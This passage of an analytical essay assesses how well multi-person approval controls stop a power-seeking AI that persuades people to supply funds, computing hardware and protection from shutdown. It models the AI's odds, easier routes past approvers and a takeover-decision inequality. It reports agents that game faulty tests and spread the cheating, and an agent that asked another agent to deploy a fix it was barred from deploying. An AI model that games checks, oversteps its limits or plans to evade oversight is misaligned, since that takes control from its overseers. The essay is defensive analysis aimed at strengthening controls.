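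For a small group, the formula gives almost no guidance. Ten people could stay below a 5% risk for about 1,250 years with the lowest x, or about 21 years with the highest. The lowest values are partly the result of Grimes counting everyone who might have known, including the entire staff of the National Security Agency. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, x would be 100 times higher. Grimes accepts that x varies with how committed the members are, and notes that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly.

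At a reporting rate of 5%, approaching one person who refuses is as risky as having about 12,000 members keep the secret for a year at Grimes's lowest value of x, or about 200 at his highest. If those figures are even roughly right, recruiting people is much riskier for the AI than relying on existing members to stay silent.

Grimes's model also assumes that members know they have something to hide. Someone who sincerely believes what an AI told them may not know there is a secret, and will happily tell colleagues about the project. The story that spreads, about needing more computers, sounds harmless and doesn't harm the AI unless a listener has reason to doubt it.

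### Easier routes and what they cost

The AI in these calculations approaches people more or less at random. A capable AI would choose whom to approach, and each of the obvious ways to choose would improve its chances but leave some limit in place.

It could look for people who control their own resources, since getting one consent before a report is much easier than getting three. But the 69% chance was based on an endless supply of candidates, and few people can send $210 million without asking anyone. If there are only five suitable people, the chance of winning one over before a report falls to 37%. Large fortunes are also mostly in shares and property, so the owner would need brokers, lawyers and perhaps a lender to turn them into cash, and other investors might notice a big sale.

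Collecting smaller sums from more people again creates the risk of being reported. Raising $210 million from people with $5 million each takes 42 consents. With a 69% chance for each, the AI would get all 42 before the first report about once in six million attempts. If only one report in ten has any effect, the chance of getting all 42 before one that does is 16%. Success therefore depends almost entirely on whether anyone connects the reports.

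Using unwitting helpers removes much of that danger. A salesperson who fills an ordinary order is almost certain to agree, has nothing to report and, in Grimes's terms, doesn't count toward N. The low count in the four-step plan relies on five such helpers, plus the staff.

Unwitting helpers cooperate only while the requests look ordinary, which limits the size of the plan. A supplier who would ship eight servers to an unknown customer without asking questions will ask about an order for 750. Unwitting helpers also expect payment, so they can't replace the first step. They keep honest records because they have no reason to falsify them, so an investigator will find real invoices, delivery addresses and electricity bills. Nobody can unknowingly defy an order to switch the machines off, so the last step needs people who understand at least part of what they are doing.

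The AI could also persuade someone to found an organization with weak controls. The founder can write rules that let one person approve everything, and there are no long-serving colleagues to object. But the bank, the chip supplier and the data center would still have to agree, and they examine companies with no history most closely. As the company grows, it needs lenders, accountants and engineers, each of whom can refuse to help or report what it is doing. The founder can also change her mind, and if hers is the only approval required inside the company, that alone can stop the plan.

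Some organizations with weak controls are already large. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could persuade a dictator to help in exchange for technological or political advantages. They also cite an argument that autocratic governments are more likely to make mistakes that favor a rogue AI because they lack checks and balances. This looks like the best case for the reply that an AI can choose its route, since a dictator is a single decision-maker with the resources of a state. But there are few dictators, and a state that starts buying chips or building data centers on an unusual scale attracts attention from other states, which the dictator doesn't control.

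Finally, the AI could wait. Bengio and colleagues think it might earn a person's trust before trying to influence them, and then only nudge them toward one of two options they were already considering. If the person doesn't notice the attempt, they can't report it. Waiting also gives organizations time to relax their checks or hand them over to other AI systems.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may retrain or replace it. Suppose it has a 50% chance of still running, with the same goals, a year from now. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance of success. An AI that needs three approvals might benefit from waiting if a year of building trust raised its chance from 2% to 10%. One that already has a 69% chance can't double it, so it would do better to act now. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that knows it is about to be shut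 down may accept a much higher risk of discovery. AI systems that expect to keep running for a long time therefore have the most reason to plan cautiously.

### Many routes and easy routes

Yudkowsky replies that an AI can always choose another path. This tells us about the number of paths but not how likely any of them is to work, which an AI would also consider when deciding whether to try.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates these questions in analyzing when trying to take over would be rational for an AI. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and must care about results far enough in the future for a takeover to help. A plan that requires purchase orders and board meetings could take a year or more, which rules out an AI that cares only about finishing today's task.

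The AI's incentives must also favor the attempt. In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee considering whether to steal $10 million from her company. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money for a life on the run, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how much she fears getting caught.

These factors fit into a simple inequality. Let V be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing along the way, let F be the loss from failing, and let B be the value of its best honest alternative. If s is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

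s > (B + F) / (V + F)

With V at 100, F at 50 and B at 10, the AI would try a plan only if its chance of success were at least 40%. It would try a plan that needs one consent, which has a 69% chance, but not one that needs three, which has a 2% chance. An imperfect control can therefore prevent an attempt, as long as failing would leave the AI worse off than not trying. If the AI expects its developer to shut it down anyway, B might be −50, as bad as failing. The required chance then drops to zero, and any plan is worth trying.

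Carlsmith argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in very many ways. Such an AI can ignore what it would lose by failing and avoid any method it objects to. When takeover is merely possible, the AI has to weigh that loss.

Having many routes makes success likely only if the AI can keep trying after most of them fail. A hundred independent routes with a 2% chance each would give it an 87% chance overall if it could try them all. If the first serious report leads people to switch it off, it may get to try only a few. The objection from organizations is therefore strongest where people notice failed attempts and act on them, and weak where people refuse the AI without telling anyone.

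Multi-person controls are an example of what Carlsmith calls option control, which limits what an AI can do. Developers can combine them with motivation control, which shapes what the AI wants. An AI with a strong aversion to lying might be able to avoid lying if its plan could use hacking or weapons instead. That would be much harder if the plan relied only on persuasion, because nearly every route would involve misleading somebody about what the money or the machines are for.

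## When AI systems do the approving

In nearly every calculation so far, the AI had to mislead a person. If a company hands its approvals to software, its rules can still require four approvals for a payment, but there may be no person for the AI to persuade.

### Power that needs fewer people

Anyone seizing power has always needed help, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse. They argue that AI capable of doing those jobs would remove this limit. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, including systems the army later buys.

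Some coups have had very few active participants; ten soldiers reportedly carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, so the soldiers who could have intervened matter too. A fully automated army would have no such soldiers.

In this scenario, a human wants power and the AI systems obey, so nobody has to be persuaded. Davidson and colleagues mention that someone could instead use extremely persuasive AI to get people to hand over the government, but they leave this path out of their analysis. The two dangers could still combine. In the earlier example, an AI had a 30% chance of persuading a leader to give an extraordinary order, and needing three reluctant subordinates to agree cut the chance of success to about 4%. If obedient AI systems replace the subordinates, the chance returns to 30%.

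Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. An army of such systems could refuse more reliably than human soldiers do. But Davidson and colleagues also warn that an AI system usually knows less than a person about its situation, which makes it easier to fool. The colonel who held up the helicopters in Seoul noticed that nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. A developer could train an AI controller to ask what a flight is for, but somebody would have to think of that beforehand.

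*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires no coordinated attempt to gain power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States that live on oil money instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI systems produce most of the wealth. Each decision to replace a person with AI may be sensible on its own. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it.

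Replacing human approvers with AI systems differs from persuasion because it doesn't depend on anyone believing something false. It matters to the objection because the people who must agree could be replaced before any AI tries to persuade them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar adds that society's checks on power developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not carry over to AI workforces that act much faster.

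Both works are arguments about what more capable AI could lead to, and the process may stop well short of the outcomes they warn of. A company that loses money through bad approvals has a reason to keep people involved. Figures from 2026 give some idea of how companies are making that choice.

### What companies had handed over by 2026

Software companies have gone furthest in letting AI systems approve work. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that an internal AI agent merges more than half of all the code. Several AI reviewers examine each change, and people check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward the riskier ones. Some parts of the codebase still require a person to approve every change.

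Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the website hosting company uses an AI system to review pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. The system labels each change as high or low risk and approves the low-risk ones itself. The average wait fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Engineers later undid none of the 671 changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed.

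These results are encouraging about ordinary mistakes, which tend to break something people notice. They are weaker evidence about deliberate harm, because nobody undoes a harmful change that appears to work. Engineers can also reverse a bad code change in minutes, while a company often can't recover a wrong payment.

Human review has also become patchy in public software projects. Amplifying, which tracks AI agents' work on the code-sharing site GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 agent-written changes that significant projects accepted in July and August 2026. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects accepted about 80% of AI-assisted changes without any explicit review when the contributors had no earlier ownership of the code. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that GitHub reports an AI agent taking part in more than one in five reviews on its site.

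Companies have been more cautious with payments. In early 2026, the research firm Forrester surveyed 1,279 people involved in their companies' financial decisions. On average, AI helped with simple tasks in 63% of core finance workflows but ran only 11% of them with minimal human input. In a survey cited by the payments company Bottomline, 58% of organizations were using or testing AI to handle suppliers' bills.

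Quadient's *Which accounts payable automation trends will matter most in 2026?* gives 32.6% as the share of invoices processed without a person. According to International Finance, only 4% of 225 midsize companies had automated the whole process from invoice to payment. Both figures could be right, because software can clear routine invoices and send unusual ones to a clerk. Both come from companies that sell such software.

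Banks seem to use AI agents widely but give them little autonomy. About 100 firms completed the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 80% of them had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave the agents a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report.

CIO Dive cites an international report that found 93% of financial firms using agents gave them autonomy. Much of the gap between 2% and 93% probably arises because the 2% figure counts only "high" autonomy, while an agent that files a document without asking already has some autonomy.

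There is less evidence about checks on customers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 57% of financial firms were at least testing AI for fraud detection, but that figure doesn't measure how often software makes the final decision about a customer.

### Where a person must still decide

Most of the remaining human approvals are required by company policy. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. Vercel requires a person to approve changes that its AI labels high-risk, including changes to payments, security and logins.

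The law does not always require a person to give approval. Public companies in the United States must carry out transactions under management's "general or specific authorization", and a general authorization could be a policy that software applies. Similarly, Vercel says the compliance standards for its code require a consistent, documented process but not a human reviewer.

Some laws require humans to do the approving. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI can't cast a board vote there. The EU's AI Act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it.

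European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect an individual, such as refusing a loan. Rules like these protect people from being wrongly identified or turned down. But a takeover that relies only on persuasion needs requests to be wrongly approved, and a customer has no reason to complain when an order that should have been refused goes through.

### Recounting the four-step plan

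How an AI system affects the number of people who must agree depends on which of three roles it has. It may advise while people decide, approve while people check a sample afterward, or approve alone.

The table applies each arrangement to the invented four-step plan, which needed between six and 43 people. In the middle column, AI systems have replaced the managers, finance staff, bank employees, sellers and data center operator who gave approvals. There are still boards that vote, three people who control the developer's model weights, and ten technical staff who understand enough to refuse. In the last column, boards let AI approve purchases of this size, and AI systems also control the weights and run the machines.

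| Step | AI advises, people decide | AI approves, people sample | AI approves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | 1 to 11 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Large-scale computing | 2 to 11 | 0 to 7 | 0 |
| Hardware and staff | 3 to 13 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Protection from shutdown | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Total | 6 to 43 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 9 |

The first column is less reassuring than it looks, because one AI may brief every approver, and they may stop checking for themselves, as the crews with an automated aid seem to have done. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays anecdotes about developers who are still formally responsible for the decision but approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments.

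Automation makes little difference to the easiest version of the plan. It cuts the number of people who must agree from six to one, but the other five were each 95% likely to agree anyway, so the chance of success rises from 23% to at most 30%. In the harder version, automation removes 34 of the 43 people. Of the nine who remain, one puts their name to a bank account and the other eight could switch the AI off. If utilities, courts and governments automated those eight decisions as well, the result would be the situation that worries Davidson, Kulveit and their colleagues.

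Having people check a sample of approvals restores some of the lost protection. In the middle column, AI handles 13 approvals in the harder version of the plan. If people later check 5% of all approvals at random, they have a 49% chance of seeing at least one of the 13. If they recognize a problem only three times in ten, their chance of catching the plan falls to about 18%. A sample weighted toward large purchases would do better, but like an audit, it would still come after the approvals were given.

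A step that needs no human approval can still fail, because an AI approver can refuse too. The assessor has to estimate the probability that the approver will agree, and should first find out which model it is. If the AI that approves the payment is a copy of the AI seeking power, the two may share the same goals. If so, the approver needs no persuading, and its probability of agreeing could be close to 1.

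### Whether AI approvers judge separately

Adding a second copy of an AI approver may provide no extra check, even if the AI is well-meaning. The copies start out identical, so they will often make the same mistake about the same request, whereas two human approvers have different training and memories. For two copies, c in the shared-error model could be close to 1.

Different companies can also rely on the same models. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms in that survey said they understood such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, so a firm with two AI checkers may not know whether both run on the same model.

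Suppose one model approves $5 million payments at 1,000 companies, and one kind of false request in 1,000 would fool it. To each company, this looks as safe as the three independent approvers in the earlier example. If each company had separate approvers, an AI that sent a false request to all 1,000 would get one payment on average and have almost no chance of getting all 1,000. If every company used the same model, the AI would usually get nothing, but one kind of request in 1,000 would bring in $5 billion.

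The average is the same, but a takeover plan that needs billions now has a real chance. However, the developer could correct the flaw everywhere once somebody reported it. The Bank of England has warned of a related danger in financial markets, where many AI agents may respond to similar information at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

AI agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

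When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

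Putting an AI reviewer in charge of acceptance solved only part of the problem. It approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

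Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every experiment used programming problems with one faulty test. An agent that approves payments has a different job and may have no test to pass. Still, the results suggest that, as a precaution, AI approvers shouldn't see other approvers' decisions until they have made their own.

The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that readily copied accepted cheats, yet it rejected nearly all the cheats when its job was to judge them. Separation of duties may therefore work to some extent even between copies of one model. However, the experiment didn't test a reviewer against an AI that was trying to persuade it.

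### What AI checkers do better

In Vaid's main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the five OpenAI models. It reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When every approver has to agree, one refusal stops the payment, so using models from several developers could be a large improvement.

Relying on one developer would be risky. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Davidson and colleagues add that separate suppliers may provide less variety than they appear to if they all used the same AI to build their systems.

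Suppose three AI checkers each have a 10% chance of approving a bad request. All three will approve it about 9% of the time if they are copies and c is 0.9, but about 3% of the time if they come from different developers and c is 0.3. These values of c are invented, but a company could measure its own with test requests, which would cost far less with AI checkers than with people.

AI checkers also don't get tired, and they can examine every transaction, where an auditor would look at a sample. Vercel pays about five cents for each risk assessment. At that price, a company could compare every request for computing power with how much its existing machines are being used, which is the comparison most likely to expose the sincere engineer's mistake.

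The human reviewers whom AI replaces didn't always review carefully. Before Vercel changed its system, people approved over half of all changes without a comment and 18% within five minutes. Replacing a second person who approves requests without thinking with an AI that reads them could make an organization safer, even though fewer people review each request.

### Keeping people for a few decisions

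The case for keeping human approvers as a backstop is strongest for acts that are rare, large and hard to reverse, such as a payment of many millions to a new recipient, access to a model's weights, or a change to the systems that monitor an AI or switch it off. A person is unlikely to share all of an AI's errors, and won't share its goals in the way another copy of the same model might.

Clinton describes an incident in which such a backstop worked. Anthropic had an AI agent that investigated faults and could write a fix but wasn't allowed to deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another agent, unprompted, to deploy a fix. A human reviewer caught this. Nothing suggests that the agent had any goal beyond repairing a bug, but it had tried to get around a limit. Clinton's lesson was to restrict what each agent can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on its instructions.

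Davidson and colleagues suggest that orders to military AI should need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders. Within AI companies, they want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work.

Human approval takes much less time if people check only a few things. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month, of which 20 exceed $1 million. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as hospital double-checks did, having a second person check every payment would take about 1,070 hours a month. Having two people spend an hour each on each of the 20 largest payments would take 40 hours.

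Delay is a bigger problem for some organizations than for others. A trading firm can't wait a day for each decision and an air defense crew can't wait a minute, but a company ordering $170 million of servers can easily wait for two people to ask what the servers are for.

The other problem is that people get into the habit of approving. A person who has watched an AI make 999 good recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely. Vercel's experience suggests that giving people less to review helps somewhat. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But reviewers still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with little scrutiny, about the same share as before. Only one change caused an incident and had to be removed. The AI had labeled it high-risk, and a person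 had approved it.

If an AI sorts requests to decide which ones a person reviews, another AI seeking power may only have to persuade the sorter that a request is routine. Vercel's sorter labels 92% of security changes high-risk, which leaves 8% that could go through without human review.

The company therefore adds fixed rules that its AI can't waive. A person must review any change that affects certain protected parts of the code or touches 100 or more files. A limit on payments can work the same way. If two people must approve any payment, or set of related payments, totaling more than $1 million, an AI can't argue its way past the limit. It would have to persuade someone with the authority to change the rule, and that change should need several people's approval too.
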